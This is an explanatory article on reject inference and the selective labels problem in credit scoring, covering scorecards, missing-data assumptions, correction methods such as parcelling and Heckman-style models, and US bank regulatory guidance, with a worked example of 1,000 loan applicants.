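# Reject inference, selective labels and missing outcomes in AI systems

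## Why a lender never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid

Reject inference means using data on rejected loan applicants to build or test a credit-scoring model, even though nobody observed whether they would have repaid. A bank finds out whether people repay by lending to them, so it has repayment histories only for the applicants it accepted. Hand and Henley wrote in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) that the true status of accepted applicants eventually becomes known, but that of rejected applicants never does.

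Banks have tried to fill this gap since the 1970s. In the 2010s, machine learning researchers studying bail decisions encountered the same gap and named it the selective labels problem. The problem also affects AI systems that block payments, refuse requests or give advice, because their outputs can prevent or change the events that would show whether those outputs were right.

### How a scorecard decides

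An application scorecard is, at its simplest, a table of points. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, explains how modelers build one in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for credit card examiners. Each question on the application form or performance category in a credit report is a *characteristic*, such as "type of residence". Each answer or entry is an *attribute*, such as "rents". Each attribute carries a number of points, and an applicant's points add up to the score. Where a high score means low risk, the bank lends at or above a cut-off and refuses below it. Some banks send applications with scores near the cut-off to an employee.

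To set the points, a modeler labels a sample of old accounts good or bad and looks for the characteristics that best separate the two groups. Banks define bad differently, but for ordinary, lower-risk customers the usual signs are a payment 90 days or more late, a debt the bank has written off, or an adverse public record such as a bankruptcy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that these signs can take up to 18 to 24 months from the start of the loan to appear. The borrowers used to build a new scorecard therefore applied two or three years before the bank started using it.

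A lender never observes how rejected applicants would have repaid, however long it waits. According to the FDIC, a development sample normally holds at least 1,000 goods, 1,000 bads and about 750 rejected applicants, and the modeler has to assume something about how the rejects would have performed. (The next section covers methods for this.) A bank could instead lend to some of them and see whether they repay, but the FDIC considered that too costly, and potentially harmful, to do just to improve a model.

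Even so, the accepted applicants are not exactly the ones whose repayment the lender observes. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, prefer the terms "financed" and "not financed" applicants. Some accepted applicants never return the contract, perhaps because another bank made a better offer, and some whom the score rejects get a loan anyway because an employee has evidence in their favour. The example below ignores the first complication and assumes that every accepted applicant takes the loan.

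### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and sorts them by score into two bands of 500, with the higher scores in band A. The cut-off lies between the bands, but staff override it to refuse 50 applicants in band A and accept 100 in band B. After two years, the lender counts 45 bad loans among the 450 it made in band A and 20 among the 100 it made in band B.

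| | Accepts | Bads among accepts | Rejects | Rejects who would have defaulted | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band A | 450 | 45 (10%) | 50 | 10 (20%) | 55/500 = 11% |
| Band B | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 140 (35%) | 160/500 = 32% |
| Both | 550 | 65 (11.8%) | 450 | 150 (33.3%) | 215/1,000 = 21.5% |

The last two columns show information the lender doesn't have. It has outcomes for 550 applicants and none for the other 450, so it can only calculate a default rate of 65/550, or 11.8%. If it had accepted everyone, 21.5% would have defaulted.

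### Fitting on accepts, testing on accepts

The missing outcomes cause two problems, the first of which is in fitting the model. A scorecard has to work for everyone who applies, but the lender has fitted it only to the people it accepted. In the example, an accepted-only model (one fitted to accepted applicants with no correction) estimates a default risk of 10% for band A, which is nearly right, and 20% for band B, where the true figure is 32%. If the lender lowers its cut-off to accept all of band B, it expects 80 of the 400 people it used to refuse to default, but 140 do. The error is largest where the lender has refused the most people, which is also where it would look for new customers.

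In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia used a nationally representative sample of US credit bureau records and found that leaving out rejected applicants significantly affected forecast accuracy.

Sampling bias also affects the test. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate problem with its own remedy, and the example of the 1,000 applicants shows why. Among the accepts, the accepted-only model predicts 65 bads, and there are 65. A model that had learned the true rates for all applicants, 11% and 32%, would predict 81.5 bads among the accepts, so it would look too pessimistic. A validator with data only on the accepts would keep the first model and reject the second, even though across all 1,000 applicants the first predicts 150 bads and the second predicts 215, which is the correct number.

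A bank has the same problem when it compares an old scorecard with a possible replacement. Hand and Adams (2011) pointed out in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation* that the test data include only applicants the old scorecard accepted. Its low scores are missing, so it has a narrower range of scores in which to separate borrowers who repay from those who don't. The new scorecard keeps more of its range, because some people with high old scores have low new ones.

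Hand and Adams first simulated an old and a new scorecard that were equally good by construction. They compared them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good applicant outscores a randomly chosen bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When they used only accepted applicants, the new scorecard had the higher AUC every time. With a weak correlation of 0.2 between the two scores, and in the setting they thought closest to practice, its false lead grew from 0.073 to 0.209 as they raised the cut-off. With a correlation of 0.8, the lead ranged from 0.016 to 0.064.

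Hand and Adams tried this on 42,000 cases from a major UK bank. They built an old and a new model, scored 22,000 test cases with the old one, and kept the best 80% as though the bank had accepted only those. The new model performed better on the kept cases, 0.661 to 0.633, but the old model was slightly better on all 22,000, 0.681 to 0.676. The differences are small, and Hand and Adams meant this only as an illustration, but a bank that trusted the first comparison would have paid for new software and retraining and got a marginally worse scorecard.

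A default rate computed on accepts will usually look too good, but a measure of ranking can look too bad, because the lender has already rejected the applicants who are easiest to rank low. Both of Hand and Adams' models had a lower AUC on the accepts than on everyone. In the running example, sorting people by band gives an AUC of 0.57 among the accepts and 0.66 among all applicants. It therefore seems too general to say, as Kozodoi and colleagues do, that testing on accepts overestimates performance because the accepts are the applicants who looked safest.

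### Three assumptions about why outcomes are missing

How much a lender can learn about rejected applicants from the accepted ones depends on why the rejected applicants' outcomes are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, based on Donald Rubin's definitions. In what follows, *x* is an applicant's recorded characteristics, *y* = 1 means default and *y* = 0 means repayment, and *a* = 1 means the lender observes the outcome.

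Repayment outcomes are **missing completely at random** when P(*a* = 1 | *x*, *y*) = P(*a* = 1), meaning every applicant has the same chance of acceptance, as if the lender drew lots. No lender works like this, and Ehrhardt and colleagues note that credit scorers always disregard this case.

Outcomes are **missing at random** when P(*a* = 1 | *x*, *y*) = P(*a* = 1 | *x*). The chance of acceptance may vary with the recorded characteristics, but among people with the same characteristics it does not depend on whether they would default. The name is confusing. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains that missing and observed values may differ systematically, so long as other observed variables fully account for the difference.

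Outcomes are **missing not at random** when P(*a* = 1 | *x*, *y*) ≠ P(*a* = 1 | *x*). This means that, among people with identical records, those who would default have a different chance of acceptance from those who would repay.

The practical difference between the last two follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the default rate among accepts with characteristics *x* as

P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *a* = 1) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*) × P(*a* = 1 | *x*, *y* = 1) / P(*a* = 1 | *x*).

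If outcomes are missing at random, the two acceptance probabilities on the right are equal and cancel. Accepts and rejects with the same record then have the same default rate, so the lender can apply the accepts' rate to the rejects. If that held within each band of the example, the rejects would include 5 bads in band A and 80 in band B, and the overall default rate would be 15.0%.

It does not hold. In band A the lender accepted 405 of the 445 people who would repay (91%) and 45 of the 55 who would default (82%). In band B it accepted 80 of 340 (24%) and 20 of 160 (12.5%). The staff who overrode the score were, on the whole, good at picking people who would repay. So the gap between 11.8% and 21.5% has two parts. The step from 11.8% to 15.0% arises because the accepts come mostly from the safer band, and the lender could correct that with the scores it has. The step from 15.0% to 21.5%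 arises because the accepts within each band are safer than the rejects for reasons the score does not contain.

Unrecorded reasons like these are common in lending. The OCC's 1997 bulletin sorted overrides into those that follow a bank policy, those based on information outside the model, such as large deposits at the bank, and those based on "gut feeling". A policy override need not cause harm if the modeler has the policy and the facts that trigger it. The other kinds are more troublesome. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an applicant who scores high enough for a loan but is refused because somebody notices a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt. The judgment is not among the characteristics available to the modeler. Ehrhardt and colleagues mention the loan officer's expertise, which is often intangible and not recorded in any file.

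A bank can also create the problem later if a privacy rule or a change of data supplier forces it to drop a variable it used in past lending decisions. Those decisions still depend on the variable, but the new model cannot include it.

An override biases the outcomes a lender sees only if the reason for it is related to repayment. If a clerk refused people by tossing a coin, the outcomes would be missing at random. Without overrides, the example lender would have accepted no one in band B and would have no outcomes there. Statisticians use the term *overlap* for the condition that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. In band B, the overrides provide this overlap but also make the accepted applicants untypical of the band.

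The lender cannot tell from its own records whether outcomes are missing at random or missing not at random. Ehrhardt and colleagues state that no test can distinguish the two, because it would need the outcomes of applicants who never got a loan. In the example, the lender's files would be the same whether 85 or 150 of the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

### Bail, medicine and software

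The same problem arises outside lending. Outcomes are called selective labels when they can be observed only in cases where an earlier decision allowed it. In the standard example, from Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, study the harder version, in which past decision makers acted on information missing from the data, so the outcomes are missing not at random. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the problem to evaluators collecting their data under the decision system they want to improve.

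"Missing", however, covers several situations that call for different evidence. In lending and bail, the outcome is *suppressed* because the decision stopped the event from happening. A refused applicant has no loan to default on. Likewise, when a fraud filter blocks a genuine payment, there is no completed payment to show the mistake. To estimate suppressed outcomes, somebody has to let some of these cases through or make an assumption about them, because more record-keeping cannot capture events that never happened.

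An *altered* outcome is observed, but only after the system's output has changed it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a prediction used in an institution is an intervention, because it changes what decision makers do and, through them, what happens to people. If a hospital alert leads a nurse to treat a patient in time and the patient recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm. Lenders also alter outcomes when they use a score to set the interest rate, since a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. Altered outcomes are easier to overlook than suppressed ones because they leave no blanks in the data. To measure the effect, an evaluator needs comparable cases in which nobody acted on the output.

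Other outcomes occur, but nobody records them where the evaluator can find them. An untested patient either has the disease or does not. A person who follows a chatbot's advice about a tax form gets some result from the tax office, but the chatbot's developer rarely learns what it was. In principle, the evaluator could collect these outcomes through a later test, a survey or another organisation's files. One AI system can produce all three kinds of missing outcome if it refuses one user's request, changes what a second user does, and has no further contact with a third.

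### What US bank regulators ask for

Banks have a formal duty to manage the risks of their models, which includes checking predictions against actual events. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026, replacing SR 11-7 from 2011. The new guidance defines *outcomes analysis* as a comparison of model outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes" to assess performance against the model's objectives and business use. Large or persistent deviations may call for adjusting or rebuilding the model.

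The example lender has no corresponding outcome for 450 of its 1,000 applicants. The guidance does not discuss outcomes that a model's own use prevents. The agencies come closest when they say that a bank's approach to outcomes analysis depends on "data availability", list data constraints among the sources of a model's inherent risk, and allow validation to vary with data limitations. A careful validator could raise the missing rejects under any of these headings, or when reviewing how the developers selected their data. But a validator could also compare predicted and actual defaults only among the accepted applicants, find that the predicted rates of 10% and 20% match the actual ones, and report that the scorecard works. The FDIC's older manual gives examiners a similar quick check, which is whether delinquency rises as scores worsen. The example lender passes that check too.

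The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they write that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. On the same day, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. That bulletin had recommended a report tracking every override, sorted by reason, which is one of the few records an outsider could use to learn how a bank's acceptances depart from its scores.

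Generative and agentic AI fall outside SR 26-2. A footnote describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves their controls to each bank's own risk management. Other AI models remain in scope, so the guidance covers a machine-learned scorecard but not an AI agent that handles loan applications. The OCC announced in April that the three agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that regulators were already questioning banks in private about how they use the technology, but had not yet prescribed anything.

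## How banks fill in the missing repayment outcomes

A lender never learns how the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but it does have their applications, which sometimes far outnumber its loans. A public data set from Lending Club, a US online lender, covers about 2.3 million accepted and 27.6 million rejected applications from 2007 to 2018. It has only nine characteristics for the rejected applications, compared with 151 for the accepted ones. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) uses this data set to test methods of reject inference.

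Lenders use rejected applications because the accepted ones can leave out whole groups of people. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, give the example of a bank that has turned down every unemployed applicant. A model fitted to that bank's accepted applicants cannot include unemployment as a predictor, because none of them is unemployed. In a milder case, default risk rises slowly with some characteristic among accepted applicants but much faster among the weaker applicants the bank rejects. From the rejected applications, the modeler can at least learn which kinds of people are missing and how many.

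US lenders also have a legal reason to consider applicants as well as borrowers. Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), is the main federal rule against credit discrimination. Under section 1002.2(p), a credit scoring system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" only if its data come from comparing "creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants" from the reasonably recent past. The Federal Reserve's parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also refers to applicants. According to the CFPB's overview of *12 CFR Part 1002*, the April 2026 amendments concerned other matters, such as disparate impact and special lending programs.

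Read literally, the definition covers people the lender refused. But it does not mention reject inference or explain how a lender could tell that somebody who never got a loan was non-creditworthy. Its legal effect is also narrow. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* explains that a scoring system must meet the definition to use age as a predictor. It also suggests two ways to check that a system still works. A lender can calculate the delinquency rate in each score interval of its loan portfolio, or compare recent applicants with the population it used for validation. The first check covers only accepted applicants and the second needs no repayment outcomes, so a lender could do both without any evidence on how rejected applicants would have repaid.

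Most of the simpler methods amount to deciding how many rejects to count as bad. The table shows the default rates that the example lender, with 550 accepts and 450 rejects, would get from each method.

| Method | Band A | Band B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every reject as bad | 19% | 84% | 51.5% |
| Extrapolation, 50% cut-off | 9% | 4% | 6.5% |
| Extrapolation, 15% cut-off | 9% | 84% | 46.5% |
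| Fuzzy augmentation | 10% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Re-weighting | 10% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Parcelling, factor 1.5 | 10.5% | 28% | 19.25% |
| True rates | 11% | 32% | 21.5% |

### Labelling every reject

The crudest approach is to label every rejected applicant as bad. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) note in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* that this assumes a sufficiently high default rate among the rejects. In the example, two-thirds of the rejects would have repaid, so the method wrongly labels 300 applicants as bad. The new scorecard then mostly reproduces the old decisions, because nearly all the "bads" in its data are people the lender rejected.

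Extrapolation uses the accepted-only model to decide which rejects to call bad. Crook and Banasik, in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, describe a version with a hard cut-off:

1. Fit a model to the accepts.
2. Use it to estimate each reject's probability of default.
3. Label a reject bad if the estimate is above a chosen cut-off, and good otherwise.
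4. Fit a new model to the accepts, with their real outcomes, and the rejects, with their assigned labels.

The modeler has to assume that the accepted-only model is right about the rejects and that turning its probabilities into a yes or no does little harm. The second assumption fails badly in the example. The model estimates a default risk of 10% in band A and 20% in band B, so a cut-off of 50% labels all 450 rejects as good, and the overall default rate falls to 6.5%. The new scorecard also wrongly ranks band A as riskier than band B, at 9% against 4%, because band B now includes 400 rejects labeled as good alongside its 20 real defaults.

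With a cut-off of 15%, the 400 rejects in band B are all labelled bad and the overall rate rises to 46.5%. No cut-off gives a result in between, because everyone in a band has the same estimate. A real scorecard has many more score values, so its results would change less abruptly. Still, defaults are usually uncommon, and Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that the most likely label for most, if not all, rejects is then "good". Crook and Banasik add that extrapolation makes the new model look more precise than it is, because it treats the assigned labels as real observations.

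Some modelers repeat steps 2 to 4, using each new model to relabel the rejects until the labels stop changing. This method, called iterative reclassification, adds no further information about repayment. In the example, the second round changes no labels. With the 50% cut-off, the new estimates for bands A and B are 9% and 4%, so every reject stays good. With the 15% cut-off, they are 9% and 84%, so band A's rejects stay good and band B's stay bad.

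### Splitting the rejects or weighting the accepts

Fuzzy augmentation avoids the yes-or-no decision by splitting each reject into a good part and a bad part:

1. Fit a model to the accepts and estimate each reject's probability of default, *p*.
2. Enter each reject in the data twice, as a bad with weight *p* and as a good with weight 1 − *p*.
3. Fit a new model to the accepts, each with weight 1, and the weighted copies of the rejects.

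In band A, the 50 rejects count as 5 bads and 45 goods. In band B, the 400 rejects count as 80 bads and 320 goods. Adding the 65 real bads gives 150 out of 1,000, or 15.0%. That would be the right answer if outcomes were missing at random. But this does not improve the scorecard. Its rates are still 10% and 20%, because the rejects' outcomes came from the model the lender already had.

Ribeiro and Raimundo use the name "fuzzy augmentation" for a different procedure. They also enter each reject twice, but they weight the bad copy by the estimated probability of *rejection*. The example lender rejected 10% of band A and 80% of band B, so its rejects would count as 5 bads in band A and 320 in band B, and the overall default rate would be 39.0%. A bank that reports using fuzzy augmentation therefore needs to state which weights it used.

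A French lender, Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, has documented an internal method called Twins. The modeler fits one model of repayment to accepted applicants and one model of acceptance to all applicants. A third model then predicts repayment among accepted applicants from those two scores alone. Ehrhardt and colleagues, some of whom worked for the bank's group, show that with logistic regression this produces the same scorecard as using accepted applicants only. Data on rejected applicants help to estimate the acceptance score, but that score is just a weighted sum of characteristics that the repayment model already had.

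Re-weighting, often called augmentation, leaves the rejects out of the final model and makes some accepts count for more. Crook and Banasik set it out as follows:

1. Fit a model to all applicants that predicts whether the lender accepted them.
2. Divide the applicants into bands by their predicted chance of acceptance.
3. In each band *j*, count the accepts, A_j, and the rejects, R_j, and give every accept the weight (R_j + A_j)/A_j.
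4. Fit the good-bad model to the weighted accepts.

The weight is the number of applicants whom each accept represents. In band A it is 500/450, or 1.11, and in band B it is 500/100, or 5. The 45 bads in band A then count as 50, the 20 in band B count as 100, and the overall default rate is again 15.0%. If S_j is the score in band *j*, the assumption is

P(good | S_j, accepted) = P(good | S_j, rejected).

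Versions of the method differ in how they form the bands. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, describes software that forms them from the default risk predicted by the accepted-only model. A modeler can also skip the bands and weight each accepted applicant by one over their estimated probability of acceptance.

Re-weighting doesn't change the default rate within either band, but it can help when the model's form is too simple. Banasik and Crook illustrate this with a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Without weights, the line follows the safer applicants, who make up most of the accepts. Weighting brings its slope closer to the slope among marginal applicants, whom the lender most needs to rank correctly. If the relationship is straight, there is no bias to remove and the weights only make the estimates less precise. In the two-band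 example, one more default among the 100 accepts in band B would add five to the estimated number of bads.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that some applicants of every kind must have been accepted so that they can be weighted to represent those who were rejected. Ehrhardt and colleagues give the example of jobless people, whom lenders never finance, so no accepted applicants can represent them. A bank that has followed a known rule without exception also cannot use individual acceptance probabilities, because its acceptance model would give every accepted applicant a probability of 1. Banasik and Crook call it a paradox that perfect knowledge of the acceptance process stops the correction from working.

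### Choosing how much worse the rejects are

Parcelling allows rejects to be riskier than accepts with the same score. Szepannek gives the procedure:

1. Fit a model to the accepts and divide its scores into bands.
2. Calculate the accepts' bad rate in each band.
3. Multiply that rate by a chosen factor.
4. Label rejects in the band at random, so that they go bad at the increased rate.
5. Fit a new model to the accepts and the labelled rejects.

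The factor allows for loan officers' unrecorded reasons, which make outcomes missing not at random. With a factor of 1.5, the example's rejects default at 15% in band A and 30% in band B. This adds 127.5 expected bads and gives an overall default rate of 19.25%. Because the labels are random, a single run would typically differ from that rate by about one percentage point.

This is the closest result in the table to the true 21.5%, but only because 1.5 is fairly close to 1.76, the approximate single factor that would give the correct total. In the example, a factor of 1 would give 15.0% and a factor of 1.15 would give 16.3%. Ehrhardt and colleagues used 1.15 in every band in their experiments and described it as common in-house practice.

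The correct factors are 2 in band A and 1.75 in band B. According to Szepannek, modelers typically choose larger factors for riskier bands, but here the riskier band has the smaller factor. As Ehrhardt and colleagues put it, the factor expresses the modeler's belief about how well staff chose whom to reject, and it cannot be estimated from the data or tested against it.

### Labelling the rejects in stages

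Newer methods use machine learning to be more selective about which rejects they label. The basic version, *self-learning*, first fits a model to the accepts. It then labels only the rejects with the most confident predictions, adds them to the training data, and fits the model again. It repeats these steps until no rejects remain or a stopping rule applies.

Self-learning normally assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. In lending, they come from two populations that the lender has deliberately separated. Kozodoi and colleagues warned in 2019 that an early mistake can therefore spread, since each wrong label helps to train the model that assigns the next ones. Their "shallow" version has several precautions against this:

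1. Compare the rejects with the accepts, and drop those that look most and least like them.
2. Fit a simple labelling model to the accepts. They used logistic regression with a penalty that discourages large coefficients.
3. Among the remaining rejects, label the safest α% good and the riskiest αθ% bad. Record the scores at which these groups begin.
4. Add the newly labelled cases to the training data, refit the labelling model, and label any more rejects that pass the same two scores. Repeat until none does.
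5. Fit the final scorecard to all the labelled data, using a more flexible model. They used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

For the comparison in step 1, they used an *isolation forest*, which splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate one case from the rest. Unusual cases need fewer splits. Kozodoi and colleagues drop the least familiar rejects because a model fitted to accepts is unreliable for them, and the most familiar because they would add little information. This explanation is a better guide for implementation than the printed pseudocode, which, read literally, removes the rejects in the middle and keeps the extremes.

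The parameter θ adjusts for the higher default rate that Kozodoi and colleagues expect among rejects. In the first round, the share of bads among the new labels is θ/(1 + θ), which is half when θ is 1 and two-thirds when it is 2. So the modeler chooses how bad to assume the rejects are, as in parcelling, though the effect on the final default rate is less obvious. "Confident" is also relative, because the riskiest rejects can be labeled "bad" even if the model gives them only a 20% chance of defaulting.

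Ribeiro and Raimundo's method, Confident Inlier Extrapolation, handles familiar rejects in the opposite way. It looks for rejects that resemble people already in the training data, and labels those first:

1. Choose how many rejects to add in each round and what share of them should be bad.
2. Fit one isolation forest to the goods in the training data and another to the bads.
3. Fit a classifier to all the training data.
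4. To find new goods, take the rejects that the first forest considers typical of goods, and keep those to which the classifier gives the highest probability of being good. Find new bads in the same way with the second forest.
5. Add both groups to the training data and repeat with the remaining rejects.

If a round is meant to add 1,000 rejects with a bad share of 20%, the target is 800 goods and 200 bads, though fewer are added if not enough rejects qualify. Ribeiro and Raimundo tried shares from 7% to 40%. They criticize other methods for assuming that what is true of accepts also holds for rejects. The isolation forests keep their own method from labelling people unlike anyone in the data. But the forests cannot help when a lender accepted one of two people with identical records and refused the other for a reason it did not write down, because the reject looks like a perfect inlier.

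Banks need a way to check whether any of these methods has improved the scorecard. Ehrhardt and colleagues warn against testing a model on rejects with inferred outcomes, because the test then depends on the same guesses as the model. Kozodoi and colleagues proposed a measure called *kickout* that uses only real outcomes. It starts with a group of past accepts whom the model without reject inference would accept again. The model with reject inference then selects from a larger pool that also includes rejects, so it drops some of the original group. Kickout is the share of the group's bads that it drops minus the share of the group's goods that it drops. If the group has 10 bads and 90 goods, and the model drops 4 of the bads and 18 of the goods, kickout is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

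The result depends on what percentage of applicants the models accept, so Ribeiro and Raimundo average it over every acceptance rate from 1% to 100%. Neither version of the measure considers whether the newly accepted rejects would repay. A model could get a good kickout score by replacing known bads with rejects who would default just as often.

### Modelling what the lender did not record

Other methods start from a statistical model of how the data arose. One kind, the *generative model*, describes how characteristics are distributed among goods and among bads. The modeler usually fits it with the expectation-maximization algorithm. The algorithm uses the current model to estimate each reject's probability of being bad, then re-estimates the model from the accepts and the probability-weighted rejects. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

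This resembles fuzzy augmentation, except that the rejects can change the result. For example, if goods and bads form two clusters, unlabelled applicants help show where the clusters lie. Ehrhardt and colleagues think generative models are probably the most promising approach, partly because a modeler can compare them by how well they fit the available data, without knowing the rejects' outcomes. But these models need a stronger assumption, such as that each characteristic follows a bell curve within each group. In the running example, the band is the only characteristic, so an assumption of this kind can't help. If outcomes are missing at random, the answer is again 15.0%.

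Models in the tradition of the economist James Heckman try to correct for the lender's unrecorded reasons. They describe the lender's decision and the applicant's repayment together, with one equation for each. In a common linear form, applicant *i* has a tendency to default, *u*, and a tendency to be acceptable to the lender, *v*:

Outcome equation: u_i = β′x_i + ε_i, with default (y_i = 1) if u_i ≥ 0.

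Selection equation: v_i = γ′z_i + η_i, with acceptance (a_i = 1) if v_i ≥ 0.

The vector x_i holds the characteristics that predict default, with weights β, and z_i holds those that predict acceptance, with weights γ. The lender observes y_i only if a_i = 1. The error terms ε_i and η_i represent everything missing from the records. The model assumes they are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ.

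The correlation makes the correction possible. If staff use unrecorded facts to pick people who will repay, those facts raise the chance of acceptance and lower the chance of default, so ρ is negative. Accepted applicants then default less often than rejected applicants with the same record would. Heckman's original model is for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as an amount of money. For a yes-or-no outcome like default, Banasik and Crook recommend the *bivariate probit model with sample selection*.

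The modeler estimates β, γ and ρ together by choosing the values that make the lender's records most probable. Each applicant contributes one of three probabilities:

- accepted and defaulted: Φ₂(β′x_i, γ′z_i; ρ)
- accepted and repaid: Φ₂(−β′x_i, γ′z_i; −ρ)
- rejected: Φ(−γ′z_i)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ₂ is its two-variable version, with the correlation after the semicolon. Rejects enter only through the probability of rejection, so the model never labels them good or bad.

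The data may not be enough to determine ρ. Suppose the band is the only variable in both equations of the running example. Setting ρ to 0 gives an overall default rate of 15.0%. A value of −0.25 gives about 11% in band A, 32% in band B and 21.5% overall, which is almost exactly right. A value of −0.5 gives about 30% overall. All three values fit the lender's records equally well, because the records contain only an acceptance rate and a default rate for each band, and the model can match those four numbers whatever ρ is.

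To do better, the modeler needs an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects acceptance but has no direct effect on default. An example might be the strictness of the loan officer who happened to get the file. Banasik and Crook call it a vital feature of the method that some variables appear only in the selection equation. Without such a variable, the estimate of ρ depends on the assumed shapes of the equations and the error distribution.

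Even a well-estimated bivariate model can correct only one kind of bias. The correction can work when staff overrode the old scorecard because of facts that predict default and are missing from the new model. It does not help if they overrode the score for reasons that the new model includes, or for reasons unrelated to default. Banasik and Crook consider a bank that followed its old scorecard exactly but has since dropped a variable that predicts default. Outcomes are then missing not at random, but the model does not help because the old scorecard explains every decision, so the selection equation has no error to correlate with the error in the default equation.

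### Using repayment to other lenders

The methods so far work with data the lender already has. A credit bureau may be able to add records of how rejected applicants later repaid other lenders. These records are a *proxy label*, a substitute for the outcome the lender wanted to observe. An applicant's behaviour over the two years after applying is evidence about the missing outcome, whereas their bureau score on the day they applied is one more characteristic, which the scorecard may already include.

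According to Crook and Banasik's summary, Ash and Meester tested this idea on a sample of business leases. They used rejected applicants' repayment on loans from other suppliers to estimate the probability that each would have defaulted. At every approval rate, this method gave a share of bad leases considerably closer to the true share than a model built only on accepted applicants did.

Suppose the example lender buys such records and finds that 280 of its 450 rejects borrowed elsewhere. In band A, 40 of the 50 rejects did, and 6 of those 40 defaulted. In band B, 240 of the 400 did, and 72 of those 240 defaulted. If the lender applied these default rates, 15% and 30%, to all the rejects in each band, it would estimate an overall default rate of 19.25%. Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 gave the same figure, but this estimate is based on 78 observed defaults.

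The records also narrow the range of possible rates. Without information on the rejects, the overall rate could be anywhere from 6.5%, if they would all have repaid, to 51.5%, if none would have. If repayment elsewhere is an accurate guide, only 170 outcomes remain unknown, and the range shrinks to between 14.3% and 31.3%.

The estimate is still below 21.5% because the other lenders also chose whom to approve. In the example, 28% of the rejects who found another loan defaulted, but 42% of those who found none would have defaulted on the loan they first applied for. The bureau has no new loan to report for those who found none, so the selective labels problem returns in a smaller group. The problem would be worse if every lender used similar information and rejected the same applicants. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) also notes that buying bureau data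 on rejects, which this method requires, can be unrealistic for some institutions.

Even for people who did borrow elsewhere, the other loan may be a poor guide. Somebody who misses credit card payments may keep up with a car loan to avoid losing the car they need to get to work. The amount, the interest rate and the definition of a bad loan may also differ. A lender can reduce this problem by comparing only similar products, but it will then find fewer matches.

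The refusal itself may have changed how the person repaid. An applicant whom a bank turns down may go to a more expensive lender and default because of the higher payments. Another may borrow less, or pay back existing debts more easily without the new one. In both cases the bureau has recorded a real outcome, but it may differ from what would have happened if the bank had made the loan.

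## What theory says accepted cases alone can show

Apart from buying bureau records, the methods described so far use only the lender's existing repayment outcomes for accepted applicants and application forms for all applicants. Hand and Henley argued in *Can reject inference ever work?* that these data are not enough to improve a scorecard. Any real gain has to come from an added assumption or extra information.

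### Why rejected applications add nothing about default

Henley (1995), in *Statistical aspects of credit scoring*, the doctoral thesis he wrote under Hand, set out the argument in full. It concerns the *likelihood*, which is the probability a model gives to the data the lender actually has. To fit a scorecard, a modeler chooses the weights β that make the likelihood as high as possible. If outcomes are missing at random, the argument runs as follows:

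1. An accepted applicant with characteristics *x* and outcome *y* contributes P(*x*) × P(*a* = 1 | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*; β).
2. A reject's outcome is unknown, so the modeler has to add up both possibilities. The reject contributes P(*x*) × P(*a* = 0 | *x*) × [P(*y* = 1 | *x*; β) + P(*y* = 0 | *x*; β)].
3. The sum in square brackets is always 1, whatever β is, because every applicant would either default or repay.
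4. The rejects therefore have no effect on which β is best. The accepts alone determine it.

The rejected applications show what kinds of people apply, which helps to estimate the overall default rate. In the running example, using this information raised the estimate from 11.8% to 15.0%. But the rejected applications do not help to estimate the default rate for any particular kind of applicant.

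Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions from the accepted-only model does not solve this problem. Henley proved this for linear regression. The inferred outcomes lie exactly on the line fitted to the accepts, so the rejects add no error and that line remains the best fit.

Step 4 fails if the modeler assumes a connection between P(*x*) and β, as generative models do when they assume one bell curve for goods and another for bads. Henley points out that, with assumptions this strong and known overall shares of goods and bads, a modeler could estimate default rates from the rejects alone, without any repayment data. All the information would come from the assumed curves, and he doubts that credit data fit them.

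On this argument, a scorecard that uses rejects can beat an accepted-only one either because it has extra information or by luck. According to the abstract of *Reject Inference* (2025), some people in the field attribute any benefit to pure chance, while others consider reject inference good practice that can bring moderate gains.

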